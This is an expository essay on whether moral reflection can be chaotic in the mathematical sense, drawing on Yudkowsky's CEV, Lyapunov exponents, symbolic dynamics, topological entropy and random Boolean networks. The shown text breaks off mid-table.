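# Sensitive dependence and Lyapunov exponents in discrete changes of moral values

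## What it means to call moral reflection chaotic

Moral reflection is the process by which people revise their moral commitments in response to arguments, new facts and conflicts among their existing commitments. Philosophers ask where it would lead if someone could continue it for much longer than a human lifetime, because several theories tie what a person ought to value to what that person would value at the end. Some have called the process chaotic. In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules but magnifies tiny differences in its starting point until long-term prediction fails. It is not obvious whether moral reflection could be such a system.

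One version of the claim distinguishes regular reflection from chaotic reflection. Regular reflection resembles updating a hypothesis by Bayes's rule. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, so the order of the evidence doesn't affect the conclusion. Chaotic reflection begins when a person has picked up many local rules, including some about how to apply or repair other rules, finds them unsatisfactory and tries to generalise them into something coherent. The result then depends on which rule the person applies first and in what circumstances. Even a mind that ends up reflecting in the regular way would have to go through a chaotic period first. The worry is that people may have no reason to feel bound by the conclusion if the early steps could easily have gone differently.

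*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent machine should act on humanity's volition, meaning what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky named three quantities, ad hoc by his own account, that affect how far a machine could trust its estimate of a volition. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow, whether because of quantum randomness, facts nobody knows or a computation too long to run. Muddle is inconsistency, as in someone who would refuse the banana if offered it and complain if not. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the volition to the person's present self, ranging from ready agreement to complete incomprehension. Spread and muddle "both add to chaos", and when there is too much chaos the machine should leave the question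 open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

These terms do not correspond closely to the mathematics. Spread combines randomness, ignorance and intractability, which a student of chaos has to distinguish. Muddle is a contradiction at one moment and involves no change over time. Distance compares a present self only with its own extrapolation, in rough grades, and unlike a mathematical distance it need not be the same in both directions (a sage may find the novice easy to understand). Yudkowsky does invoke the butterfly effect when he says that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might alter the destiny of the species, but the sensitive system in that example is human history, including the programmers' choices. He leaves open whether different starting definitions of volition would lead the reflection they set going to different self-consistent end states or to essentially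 the same one.

*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, an essay on what various failures of AI design have in common, is mainly about this possibility of many end states. Someone who seeks reflective equilibrium, the condition in which general principles and particular judgments no longer conflict, stops when they find nothing left to revise. This test of completion does not depend on the values the person began with, so many different moralities could pass it, including nasty ones. Errors make matters worse, since a person struggling to reconcile the preservation of cultures with individual freedom can at any point make the task easier by discarding one of the two, and the lost value is unlikely to return. The essay adds that early noise in a long process will cause great divergence at the end. This resembles a butterfly effect, but the disturbance comes from mistakes rather than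 from the rule of reflection itself.

A related difficulty faces philosophers who hold that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. Idealisation might mean full information, a more vivid imagination, or centuries of argument among copies of oneself. These methods may yield different values, and even a single method may do so if the order in which the idealised self reads books matters. There might then be no fact about which set of values is really the person's. Some philosophers accept this as another case of vagueness. Part of this variation comes from changing the rule of reflection rather than changing the starting point under one rule.

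### States, trajectories and separation

A *state* is everything about a system at one moment that its rule of change uses. For a reflecting person, this would be all their commitments, plus anything else that affects the next revision, such as mood or the memory of a recent argument. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that follows from one starting state. Chaos is a property of deterministic systems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains determinism as unique evolution, meaning that a given state is always followed by the same history. A *metric* assigns a distance to every pair of states. The distance is zero only between a state and itself, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a route through a third state.

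With a metric in hand one can state *sensitive dependence*:

∃ε > 0 ∀x ∀δ > 0 ∃y ∃n: d(x, y) < δ and d(xₙ, yₙ) > ε

Sensitive dependence means that there is a fixed distance ε such that, for every state x and every tolerance δ, however small, some state y within δ of x has a trajectory that is more than ε away from x's trajectory at some later step n. Because ε is chosen first, the same ε must work for every state and every tolerance, so a system that is sensitive at only a few starting states does not qualify.

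The definition is silent about speed, and the separation could grow quite slowly. Scientists usually want exponential growth, which they measure with the *Lyapunov exponent*:

λ = lim(n→∞) lim(d₀→0) (1/n) ln(dₙ/d₀)

Here d₀ is the initial separation and dₙ is the separation after n steps, so λ is the average growth per step in the logarithm of a vanishingly small separation. We take the limit as d₀ goes to zero first, then the limit as n goes to infinity. For a rule that acts on a single number, the equivalent formula in Hypertextbook's *Measuring Chaos* averages the logarithm of the factor by which the rule stretches a small separation at each step.

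In the encyclopedia's example, an error grows by a factor of four, then three, then shrinks to a third, then grows by four and by two. The product is 32, the same as five doublings, so the average logarithmic growth is ln 2, or about 0.69, per step. If an error starts at a millionth of the system's full range and doubles at every step, it reaches about a thousandth of the range after ten steps and the whole range after twenty. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of one tenth of the range gets 16 good steps, and one who measures the starting state a thousand times more accurately gets 26. Another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more.

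UC Santa Cruz's course note *Lyapunov exponents* requires chaotic dynamics to be bounded and to have at least one positive exponent. The bound rules out simple growth, such as money at 10% compound interest, which has a positive exponent but only increases. Mathematicians and scientists have no agreed definition of chaos, and the encyclopedia lists counterexamples to all the usual candidates, but this one is good enough for sorting out the moral claims.

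### Four things the word runs together

Order dependence is roughly what people mean when they blame chaos on rules about rules. Ruth, for example, accepts any argument whose conclusion does not contradict something she has already accepted. One lecture argues that suffering counts equally in any creature, and another that only creatures able to make promises have moral claims. She will accept whichever she hears first and reject the other. But anyone with the lecture timetable can predict where she will end up, and swapping two lectures is a substantial change in what happens to her, not a tiny one.

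A system can also have several possible endpoints. Suppose Tomas gives loyalty to his friends a weight between 0 and 1, as against fairness to strangers, and each time he thinks about it he moves halfway towards the nearer extreme. Starting weights of 0.30 and 0.31 become 0.150 and 0.155 after one round, and the gap keeps halving, so the exponent is about −0.69. Starting weights of 0.499 and 0.501 become 0.2495 and 0.7505, because they lie on either side of the tipping point at 0.5. The system is sensitive only at that point, and the definition requires sensitivity at every state. A process that settles down like this shrinks small differences almost everywhere. One example is a person discarding a value and never recovering it.

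Most of what Yudkowsky calls spread is plain unpredictability, which the encyclopedia, following the philosopher Robert Batterman, treats as neither necessary nor sufficient for chaos. For example, a hospital committee whose principles leave two patients exactly tied might draw lots and afterwards treat the outcome as a precedent. Nobody could have forecast its policy, but the same state had two possible successors, so the process is not deterministic and the question of whether it is chaotic does not arise. Weather, on the other hand, is chaotic, yet meteorologists make useful forecasts for tomorrow.

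Sensitive dependence looks different from all of these. Ines also has a weight w for the claims of strangers, and after each bout of reflection she replaces it with 4w(1 − w). This rule is the logistic map, a standard chaotic system, and it could describe someone who overcorrects. When the weight is low, she feels guilty about neglecting strangers and raises it. When it gets close to 1, she is appalled by what her family loses and abandons nearly all of it. Suppose one version of her starts at 0.300 and another at 0.301. After eight revisions they are at about 0.45 and 0.72, and after ten at 0.04 and 0.62. The gap after eight revisions is about 270 times the original, close to the 256 that eight doublings would give, and the Lyapunov exponent of this rule is exactly ln 2 for almost every starting weight. The revisions involve no chance or outside influence, and neither version of her ever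 settles. None of the claims described above is that moral reflection works like this.

### Commitments that change in whole steps

Ines can be chaotic because her weight can differ by as little as a thousandth or a millionth. Most moral commitments don't vary by degree. For example, a person either thinks it wrong to break a promise to a dying friend or does not. The closest equivalent to a very small difference between two people is therefore a *minimal change*, the reversal of one commitment.

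Suppose a person's state is a list of yes-or-no commitments, and the distance between two states is the number of entries in which they differ, called the Hamming distance. If the tolerance δ is one half, the only state within δ of a state x is x itself, which never separates from itself, so sensitive dependence fails for every possible rule of reflection. The Lyapunov exponent can't be defined either, because its inner limit requires ever smaller gaps between distinct states, and none here is smaller than 1. Taken literally, then, neither definition can be used to distinguish stable from unstable reflection. Some definitions of chaos need no metric, but a finite list presents a further obstacle, since any deterministic path through finitely many states must eventually repeat.

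People also disagree about how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Two versions of someone might differ in one commitment out of ten, then in two, four and eight as the disagreement spreads. If every commitment counts equally, the gap grows at 0.69 per step, as Ines's does. But if the original disagreement is about torture and the rest are about table manners, someone could reasonably give torture a weight of eight. The gaps are then 8, 9, 11 and 15, and the growth rate is 0.21 per step. The weighting makes this much difference because there are only three steps. Over an endless run it would make none, because the effect of a constant factor is averaged over more and more steps and disappears.

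Reflection may well last only three steps, or thirty. With ten commitments, a difference of one can double only three times, to eight. If both versions then stop reflecting, they remain eight commitments apart. The average growth rate over n steps is then (ln 8)/n, which approaches zero as n grows. A process that doubled every disagreement until it could double no further therefore has the same long-run average as one in which nothing changed.

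The strict definition of a Lyapunov exponent is not enough to rule out chaos in moral reflection, because it is hard to apply to the weather too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Lyapunov Exponent*, the exponent strictly describes only infinitesimal gaps over infinite time, while real errors are finite and stop growing once they fill the region in which the system moves. In practice, scientists calculate exponents over finite periods and average them. They have equations with a known stretching factor at each point, so the result estimates a property of the model. Students of morality mostly lack such equations. Without a model of this kind, the figure proves little, because one can fit an exponential to any growth in error, including the doubling from one commitment to eight.

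### Whether the word is only a metaphor

A sceptic may say that all this takes a figure of speech too seriously. In *Borrowed Knowledge* (2008), Kellert, a philosopher trained in physics, studied how fields far from physics took up chaos theory, often for its prestige. In an interview for Complexity Explorer, he advised anyone who uses a metaphor to remember that it is one. He said a lawyer may find that the legal system behaves in some ways like a chaotic system, but should not announce that the Supreme Court is a strange attractor (the intricate set of states on which some chaotic systems settle). He approved of a critic who used chaos theory to show how order and randomness mingle in the work of the poet H.D., but did not try to calculate "the Lyapunov exponent of the poem".

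Applied to morals, the objection is that the word "chaotic" lends the authority of physics to claims that could be made in plain words, such as that it matters which argument a person hears first. The word can also mislead. Chaotic systems allow short-term forecasts and some control, but Kellert describes people who reasoned that governments should not try to control the economy's swings because the economy is chaotic. Someone could make the same mistake about reflection and conclude that there is no use in doing it carefully.

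The objection is a good one against most uses of the word "chaotic" so far, and, I think, against any use that specifies neither a state nor a rule.

*Extrascientific Uses of Physics* (Kellert, 2001) draws cautionary maxims from legal theorists' mistakes in borrowing from chaos theory, but it also gives a limited defence of such borrowing. Kellert told an interviewer that economists learned something useful from chaos theory, namely that an economy can swing wildly with no outside shock. The moral counterpart, worth knowing even if nobody ever computes a Lyapunov exponent, would be that two careful people can drift far apart in their values although neither made a mistake and both saw the same evidence.

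To be more than a metaphor, the claim that moral reflection is chaotic must specify the state, the rule of reflection, and what counts as a minimal change. Reruns from exactly the same state must give the same trajectory, or chance could explain the differences. Minimal changes must lead to wide separation from nearly every starting state, whereas a tipping point would produce it from only a few. The result must also hold under different sensible ways of counting disagreement. The claim can then be tested through forecasts. If small differences multiply, learning much more about a person's present commitments should extend the forecast by only a few steps. If forecasts instead keep improving in proportion to what the forecaster learns, the surprises came from ignorance rather than chaos.

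## Binary sequences, where chaos needs no distance measure

Two different states of a finite list of yes-or-no commitments must differ by at least one reversal. Two infinite lists can agree in their first million entries and still differ later, so for any pair of different lists there is another pair that is harder to tell apart. Mathematicians write such lists as sequences of 0s and 1s, and one of the simplest rules for changing a sequence is a standard example of chaos.

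### Doubling a number, deleting a digit

The *doubling map* doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.6 doubles to 1.2, which becomes 0.2. In binary, the digits after the point count halves, quarters, eighths and so on, so 0.3 is 0.0100110011… Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal, and dropping the whole part removes the digit that crossed the point. This leaves 0.100110011…, which is 0.6. The map therefore only deletes the first digit after the point. Mathematicians call this rule the *shift* when it acts on the digits alone.

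Suppose two numbers both begin with the ten digits 0110100111. One then continues 010101… and the other 101010…

| Step | First number | Second number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41341 | 0.41374 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 11 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The gap doubles at each of the first ten steps, the same growth rate of ln 2 per step that Ines showed with her weight for strangers. By then the map has deleted every digit the two numbers had in common. One number is now 1/3 and the other is 2/3, and they swap values at every later step. If their first thousand digits had matched, this would have happened after a thousand steps.

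A number's first binary digit is 0 if the number lies in the lower half of the range and 1 if it lies in the upper half. Each step brings the next digit to the front, so writing down 0 for "lower" or 1 for "upper" at every step gives the binary expansion of the starting number. *Symbolic dynamics* generalises this by dividing the states into a few labelled regions, called a partition, and studying the sequence of labels instead of the trajectory. Moving the system on by one step drops the oldest label, so the rule of change becomes the shift.

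The same approach works for Ines. Suppose an observer records only whether her weight is below or above one half. Starting weights of 0.300 and 0.301 give the same first eight entries: low, high, high, high, low, low, low, high. The ninth is low for 0.300 and high for 0.301. Her rule, which turns w into 4w(1 − w), is the doubling map on a different scale, because if we write w as sin²(πθ), each revision doubles θ. An infinite sequence of these labels therefore determines her exact starting weight.

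This works only if the partition is well chosen. If the observer of the doubling map had cut the range at one quarter instead of one half, the starting values 1/3 and 2/3 would both be labeled "upper" at every step, so their records would be identical.

### Closeness without distance

Two different binary sequences can represent the same number. The binary expansions 0.0111… and 0.1000… are equal, as 0.999… and 1 are in decimal, but their digits after the point differ in every place. From here on, the states are the sequences themselves, with no distance between them unless we define one.

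Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies closeness without measuring distance. It starts from a choice of *open sets*. For binary sequences, each basic open set contains all the sequences that begin with a given string, such as 0110, and any union of these sets is also open. A longer string gives a smaller set, so two sequences are close if they begin with the same long string. No mathematical rule determines which sets should count as open. Benatti, Verjovsky and Zertuche say in *Discrete Dynamical Systems Embedded in Cantor Sets* that the choice depends on what one wants to measure and how accurately.

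They then define a weak form of sensitive dependence using only open sets. There must be a fixed number p such that, for every sequence and every q, however large, some other sequence agrees with it in the first q digits but at a later step differs from it somewhere in the first p. For the shift, p can be 1, because if we change only digit q + 1, the changed digit comes first after q steps.

### Devaney's conditions and the theorem that removes one

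Robert Devaney's textbook on dynamical systems popularized a definition of chaos for continuous rules, under which states that are close enough have successors as close as one likes. The definition has three conditions. The rule must be *transitive*, meaning that for any two open sets, some trajectory starting in the first later enters the second. Its *periodic* states, which return exactly to where they began, must be *dense*, meaning that every open set contains one. The rule must also have sensitive dependence.

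The shift easily meets both conditions. The sequence 0110111… begins with 0110, and after four steps it becomes a sequence that begins with 111. Repeating the block 0110 forever gives a periodic state among the sequences that begin with 0110.

Transitivity and dense periodic states can be defined using only open sets, but sensitivity requires a distance. This is awkward because a definition of chaos ought to survive a change of scale, such as replacing Ines's weight w with θ. In *On Devaney's Definition of Chaos*, Banks, Brooks and colleagues (1992) proved that a continuous rule on any infinite metric space must be sensitive if it is transitive and has dense periodic states, so the sensitivity condition is redundant. The theorem fails on finite spaces. For example, a traffic light that cycles through red, green and amber is transitive and all its states are periodic, but it does not magnify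 small differences.

The proof shows that, of two suitably chosen states near any state x, at least one must separate from it. Since the space is infinite and periodic states are dense, there are at least two separate cycles. Call the distance between them 8δ. Any state x is then at least 4δ from one of the cycles. There is a periodic state p, arbitrarily close to x, that returns to its starting point every n steps. By transitivity, there is also a state y, just as close to x, that later comes near the distant cycle and stays within δ of it for n steps. One of those n steps has a number divisible by n, and at that step p is back near x's starting point while y is still near the distant cycle. So p and y are more than 2δ apart. The trajectory of x can't be within δ of both, so at least one of them has separated from it by more than δ.

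If we switch to another distance that gives the same open sets, the size of δ changes, but some δ always exists. Taylor (2013), in *Chaos in Topological Spaces*, combines the two remaining conditions into one by calling a rule chaotic if any two open sets share a periodic orbit. He also extends the theorem to some spaces on which no metric can be defined. His example assigns a 0 or a 1 to each member of an uncountable set, arranges the members in endless rows and shifts every row by one place. This could matter for morals if the cases people judge vary continuously, for instance in how much pain an act causes, because no list could then contain them all. But Taylor points out that sensitive dependence is the only part of the definition that an experiment can detect, so an experimenter who wants to show chaos still has to check whether nearby starting points separate.

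Other definitions of chaos don't require periodic states. *Rendezvous with Sensitivity* (2019), a paper on definitions of chaos, describes one by Auslander and Yorke that keeps transitivity and sensitivity. It has to include sensitivity because transitivity alone doesn't guarantee it. For example, repeatedly rotating a circle by an irrational fraction of a full turn carries points from every arc into every other, but it has no periodic states and doesn't change the distance between any two points. Another definition, by Li and Yorke, requires an uncountable set of states in which the trajectories of any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and repeatedly separate. Any system that is chaotic in Devaney's sense is also chaotic in theirs.

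For moral reflection, transitivity is probably the hardest condition to meet. It requires that, for any starting set of commitments, some slight variation on them eventually leads to almost any other outlook. If people sometimes discard a value and can never recover it, outlooks without that value never lead to outlooks with it. Such a process isn't chaotic in Devaney's sense over the whole range of outlooks, even if it magnifies small differences among those that remain.

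### Three distances and three exponents

The Lyapunov exponent depends on the choice of distance. If two sequences first differ at place m, we could define the distance between them as (1/2)ᵐ, (1/10)ᵐ or 1/m. All three obey the laws of distance and give the same open sets, because being within a small distance of a sequence always means sharing its initial digits. The number of shared digits depends on which distance we use. Two sequences less than 1/100 apart agree in at least the first 6 digits under (1/2)ᵐ, the first 2 under (1/10)ᵐ and the first 100 under 1/m.

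Each step of the shift moves the first difference one place forward, so after n steps it is at place m − n. If the distance is (1/2)ᵐ, it grows by a factor of 2ⁿ, and the average logarithmic growth per step is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the distance is (1/10)ᵐ, the factor is 10ⁿ and the exponent is ln 10, or about 2.30. If the distance is 1/m, the factor is m/(m − n). The exponent is calculated by first letting the initial distance go to zero, so m goes to infinity while n stays fixed. The factor then tends to 1, and its logarithm, and therefore the exponent, is 0.

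The shift is still sensitive under the distance 1/m, because repeated shifts eventually bring any two different sequences to distance 1, the maximum. So sensitive dependence doesn't require a positive exponent. Other distances give other exponents. Under βᵐ, with β between 0 and 1, the exponent is ln(1/β), which can be any positive number, and under (1/2) to the power m² it is infinite.

Giving torture eight times the weight of table manners made no difference over an infinite run, because one distance was never more than eight times the other. Here (1/2)ᵐ is 5ᵐ times as large as (1/10)ᵐ, and this factor grows without limit as m increases.

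Benatti and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by taking logarithms to base 1/β. The shift then has an exponent of 1 for any β, because the exponent in effect counts how many places the first disagreement moves forward at each step. That is a sensible thing to count, but no choice of base gives an exponent of 1 under the distance 1/m. More general rules don't remove the need for a distance either. *Lyapunov exponents, expansiveness and entropy for set valued maps* (Pacifico and Vieitez, 2018) defines exponents for rules that have no derivatives and may give several successors to one state, but the states still belong to a metric space.

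For the doubling map we can defend (1/2)ᵐ as a distance because it roughly matches the ordinary distance between two numbers, but lists of moral verdicts have no ordinary distance for it to match. If someone reported that moral reflection had an exponent of 2.30, the figure might depend more on how steeply they had chosen to discount later items in the list than on moral reflection.

### Counting trajectories instead

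*Topological entropy* avoids this problem by counting trajectories rather than measuring the gaps between them. Adler, Konheim and McAndrew (1965), in *Topological entropy*, introduced it, and Bruin (2024), in *Notes on Topological Entropy*, sets out their definition beside later ones. It begins with an *open cover*, a collection of open sets that between them contain every state. One can think of the sets as the possible readings of a crude instrument. Given a cover U, let N(U) be the smallest number of its sets that still contain every state. Let Uₙ be the cover whose sets correspond to n readings in a row, so that each set contains the states that could give one particular reading now, another after one step, and so on. The entropy is the rate at which the number of necessary sets grows with n, for the cover that makes this rate as large as possible:

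h = sup over U of lim(n→∞) (1/n) ln N(Uₙ)

If no cover attains the largest rate, sup is the value that the rates approach. The definition assumes that the space is *compact*, which means that every open cover contains finitely many sets that together cover the space. The space of binary sequences is compact.

For the shift, take the cover with two sets, the sequences that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1. Two readings in a row give four sets, for the openings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n readings give 2ⁿ. These sets don't overlap, so all of them are needed, and the rate is (1/n) ln 2ⁿ, or ln 2. An instrument that reads the first k digits at once gives 2ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ sets after n readings, and its rate still tends to ln 2 as n grows. By compactness, for any given cover there is some k that makes this instrument at least as fine, so no cover can give a higher rate. The entropy is therefore ln 2,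 and the calculation uses no distance measure.

Rufus Bowen later gave a version that does use a distance. Bruin explains it in terms of poor eyesight. Someone who can't tell apart two states within ε of each other may still be able to tell their trajectories apart by waiting. Bowen counted how many n-step trajectories such a person could distinguish, took the count's growth rate as n grows, and then let ε shrink to zero. On a compact metric space, the result always equals the one from open covers. Under each of the three distances above, for example, seeing to within ε means seeing a fixed number of initial digits, and the count again doubles at every step.

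*Dimension and Entropy*, a set of lecture notes from Stony Brook, describes the same quantity as the average information per step needed to specify a long trajectory. For the shift, this is one binary digit. Entropy is zero for Tomas, who moved halfway towards the nearer extreme each time he thought about loyalty. He can produce only two kinds of history in the long run, so the number of distinguishable histories doesn't keep growing.

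The lecture notes also help explain how the exponent can vary while the entropy stays the same. The *box dimension* of a space measures how quickly the number of small pieces needed to cover it grows as the pieces shrink. If each piece splits into two and each new piece is a times the size of the original, the dimension is ln 2/ln(1/a).

| Distance, if the first difference is at place m | Lyapunov exponent | Box dimension | Topological entropy |
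|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2)ᵐ | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 1 | ln 2 |
| (1/10)ᵐ | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 | ln 2/ln 10 ≈ 0.30 | ln 2 |
| 1/m | 0 | infinite | ln 2 |

In the first two rows, the exponent times the dimension equals ln 2. A distance measure that makes trajectories separate faster also lowers the dimension of the space by the same factor, so the variety of possible trajectories does not increase.

Entropy also has a weakness, because it describes the system as a whole. Suppose we combine the shifting sequences with a separate, much larger set of states that never change. The entropy is still ln 2, although most states are stable. Positive entropy in moral reflection would therefore show that the number of possible histories grows exponentially somewhere in the system, but not that a typical person's reflection was unstable.

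### Spaces that are not compact

Banks and colleagues show that on a compact space, even sensitivity does not depend on which distance we use, as long as the open sets stay the same. The pairs of states at least δ apart form a compact set. Under another such distance, these pairs may be closer together, but because the set is compact, it has a closest pair, and the two states in that pair are still a positive distance apart. That distance can serve as the new δ.

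Without compactness there may be no closest pair. Suppose Amara thinks that the suffering of 100 chickens matters as much as that of one human, while Bruno thinks the number is 101, and both double their figures after every round of reflection. After ten rounds Amara is at 102,400 and Bruno at 103,424, so the gap has grown from 1 to 1,024. Under ordinary distance, doubling is sensitive everywhere on the positive numbers. But Bruno's figure is always 1% above Amara's. If the distance between two figures is the difference between their logarithms, the gap is about 0.00995 after every round. Doubling preserves every gap under this distance, although both distances give the same open sets. Banks and colleagues give essentially this example, for numbers greater than 1.

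Both ways of measuring distance seem reasonable for an exchange rate between species, but they give different results on whether Amara and Bruno are drifting apart. Bowen's entropy, extended to spaces like this one, also depends on the choice of distance. It is ln 2 under ordinary distance and zero under logarithmic distance.

This isn't chaos, because the figures only grow. But Banks and colleagues note that some transitive rules also lose their sensitivity under a change of scale. A rule that is transitive and also has dense periodic states can't lose it, because their theorem guarantees sensitivity under every distance that gives the same open sets.

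More recent work finds that related properties also depend on the distance measure. A rule is *expansive* if there is a fixed distance such that any two different states, however close, are at some time at least that far apart. Artigue and Ferrari (2026), in *Metric-Independent Expansiveness*, recall that doubling on the entire number line is expansive under ordinary distance but not under a distance obtained by wrapping the line around a circle, which squeezes large numbers together. They prove that, for a broad class of spaces, a reversible rule is expansive under every suitable distance exactly when it stays expansive after one adds a single fixed point at infinity. Doubling does not stay expansive, because the extra point closes the line into a circle, and no reversible continuous rule on a circle is expansive. *Equicontinuity, Transitivity and Sensitivity* (2019) uses doubling on the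 number line with zero removed to show that a rule can pass a stability test based only on open sets and still be sensitive under ordinary distance.

Anyone who claims that moral quantities with no upper limit, such as exchange rates or the number of beings that count, change chaotically therefore has to justify their choice of distance measure. This isn't necessary for yes-or-no verdicts, as long as the open sets are those of the space of binary sequences.

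### What an endless sequence could stand for

One obvious reading takes the sequence as a person's verdicts on an unending list of cases, with a 1 for each act they think wrong. The open sets then have a natural meaning. Two people are close if they give the same answers to a long questionnaire, and nobody has to decide how much a disagreement about torture counts against one about table manners. Reflection is sensitive if there is a fixed, short list of cases such that, for any person and any questionnaire, however long, somebody else could give the same answers and still come to disagree with that person about a case on the list. Reflection would not be sensitive if people never changed their minds, because two people who gave the same answers to a questionnaire that included the short list would always agree about the cases on it.

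The order of the cases is arbitrary. Benatti and colleagues show that renumbering the digits preserves the open sets, and therefore the weak form of sensitivity, although it can distort distances without limit.

On this reading, the shift is a poor model of reflection. It would replace a person's verdict on each case with their verdict on the next case, so that today's view of euthanasia became tomorrow's view of eating meat. If the shift instead represents a person with fixed verdicts who meets one case a day, nobody changes their mind. Two people who agree on the first ten cases and disagree on the eleventh disagreed from the start, and the shift only reveals this on the eleventh day.

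In a sense every deterministic rule does this, because the starting state fixes the whole future. Ines's reflections read out the binary digits of θ. But a rule can also make verdicts change in response to one another, instead of only bringing old ones to the front. Suppose the cases form a line that is endless in both directions, and at each step a person judges an act wrong exactly when their verdicts on the two neighbouring cases differ. Nobody reasons like that, but it shows how a change can spread. If we reverse one verdict, the disagreement with the original sequence moves outwards by one place per step, and after a hundred steps it reverses the verdict on a case a hundred places away. Benatti and colleagues simulated this rule and three others on a thousand digits. They classed this one as chaotic, while under one of the others the disagreement stayed within a small region.

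A more serious doubt is whether anyone has an endless state at all. A person probably doesn't hold a verdict on the ten-thousandth case before hearing of it. They may have principles that would produce one, but then the principles are the state and the endless list is only their output. If a human being could hold only finitely many sets of principles, some finite questionnaire can distinguish all the sets that ever lead to different verdicts, and sensitivity fails under any rule of reflection. The same doubt applies to Ines, since few people's concern for strangers is defined to a million decimal places.

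The sequence could also stand for the considerations a person will meet, with a 1 for each day that brings an argument for some view and a 0 for each day that brings one against. Ruth accepts the first lecture she hears and rejects any that contradicts it. Her state would then include the rest of the lecture timetable, and the rule would take the next lecture off the timetable and apply it to her commitments. Two timetables that agree for ten weeks and then differ count as close, and the system combining Ruth and the timetable is sensitive.

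But the combined system would be just as sensitive if Ruth were a dogmatist who ignored every lecture. Its entropy would be ln 2, all of it from the timetable. Any process with outside influences, even one that depends on tossing coins, becomes deterministic if we include the future influences in the starting state. It can then look chaotic however little it responds to them. To find chaos in Ruth herself, we would have to fix the timetable and vary only her commitments.

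## Networks of yes-or-no variables, where every path must repeat

We can look for chaos in a person, rather than in the arguments that reach them, by assuming that there are no further outside influences and that the person's commitments act only on one another. Suppose Leila has three possible commitments: that killing animals for food is wrong, that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and that the law should ban slaughter. Whenever she reflects, she reconsiders all three at once. She will hold the first if she now holds both of the others, the second if she now holds at least one of the others, and the third if she now holds both of the others.

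In each three-digit state, 1 stands for a commitment Leila holds and 0 for one she doesn't. If she starts at 111 or 000, she stays there. From 101 she moves to 010 and then to 000. From 011 she moves to 110 and alternates between the two forever. Luque and Solé use the same three rules as an example in *Lyapunov Exponents in Random Boolean Networks*, without the moral reading. A *Boolean network* is any system like this one, with N nodes that each have the value 0 or 1 and a fixed rule that computes their next values from their current ones.

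Every trajectory in a Boolean network ends in a cycle. N nodes have 2ᴺ possible states, so a trajectory must repeat a state within its first 2ᴺ + 1 states. The rule gives each state only one successor, so the trajectory then repeats the same sequence of states indefinitely. Leila has eight possible states, so she must have returned to an earlier one by the eighth step.

The loop can be very long. In *Boolean Dynamics with Random Couplings*, Aldana, Coppersmith and Kadanoff review networks with random connections and rules. If each node depends on only one other, cycles are short. In networks of 15 nodes, which have 32,768 states, they found hardly any cycles longer than ten steps. If each node depends on all the others, each step leads to a state that is effectively picked at random, until the trajectory reaches one it has already visited. This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people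 give an even chance that two share a birthday. The typical cycle length is therefore around the square root of the number of states, or 2ᴺᐟ². With 100 commitments and one revision a day, that is about three trillion years. Knowing that reflection must eventually repeat itself is therefore little help in predicting what happens in a lifetime, or even in a very long idealised reflection.

### Why no finite network is sensitive

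A system with a finite list of yes-or-no commitments cannot have sensitive dependence, because that requires other states arbitrarily close to each state. Under the Hamming distance, no two different states are within one half of each other. Under any other distance, there is still a smallest distance r > 0 between different states, because there are only finitely many pairs. Sensitive dependence therefore fails whatever the system's rule and however much weight the distance gives to each commitment.

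The argument also works with open sets alone. In a finite metric space every single state forms an open set, and mathematicians call this choice of open sets the *discrete topology*. No system is sensitive under this topology, even one with infinitely many states. Any two different states count as separated immediately, but the definition of sensitivity also requires every open set around a state to contain a second state, and the set containing only the first state does not. Benatti and colleagues therefore contradict the definition when they remark in passing that every system is sensitive under the discrete topology.

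A finite system can meet Devaney's other two conditions, as the traffic light does, but only if all its states lie on one cycle. Leila's alternation between 011 and 110 meets both if we ignore her other six states.

A system that responds to outside influences need not repeat its path. In *Introducing the truly chaotic finite state machines and theirs applications in security field*, Guyeux, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe machines that receive a new input at each step, which selects the entry to update. Suppose that each day a news story prompts Leila to reconsider one commitment. She can then be in the same state twice and move to a different state each time. From 011 she reaches 111 if she reconsiders the first commitment first, but she ends up at 000 if she begins with the third. Guyeux and colleagues count the infinite sequence of inputs as part of the state, and prove that the combined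 system meets Devaney's definition exactly when some series of inputs leads from any state of the machine to any other. Leila's system does not meet this condition, because no news story can move her from 111 or 000. Even when a machine does meet it, the disorder may come from outside, as it did from Ruth's lecture timetable. For one machine with N entries, they give a topological entropy of ln N, which is also the entropy of a free choice among N options at every step.

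### Reversing one commitment

Luque and Solé accept that strict chaos is impossible with finitely many states and use *damage spreading* instead. They reverse one entry of a state, run the original and altered states under the same rule, and count the differences after each step. A network counts as chaotic if the damage grows to a size comparable to the whole network. In Leila's case, the result depends on where she starts. If we reverse the second entry of 111, the differences grow from one to two to three, and she loses all her commitments. If we reverse any entry of 000, the damage disappears within two steps.

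Stuart Kauffman introduced random Boolean networks in 1969 as models of genes. Each node has K inputs, picked at random from all the nodes, and a random table that gives its next value for every combination of inputs. The physicists Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau later calculated how a difference between two states of a large network of this kind changes over time, on average.

Let y be the share of nodes in which the two states differ. All K inputs of a node agree with probability (1 − y)ᴷ, and then the node's next value is the same in both. With probability 1 − (1 − y)ᴷ at least one input differs, so the two states use different rows of the node's table. If the rules are unbiased, each row contains a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and two rows differ half the time. The share of differing nodes after one step is therefore

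y′ = (1 − (1 − y)ᴷ)/2

The table shows what happens when two states differ at first in 1% of their entries, and also when they differ in half.

| Step | K = 2, from 0.01 | K = 3, from 0.01 | K = 3, from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
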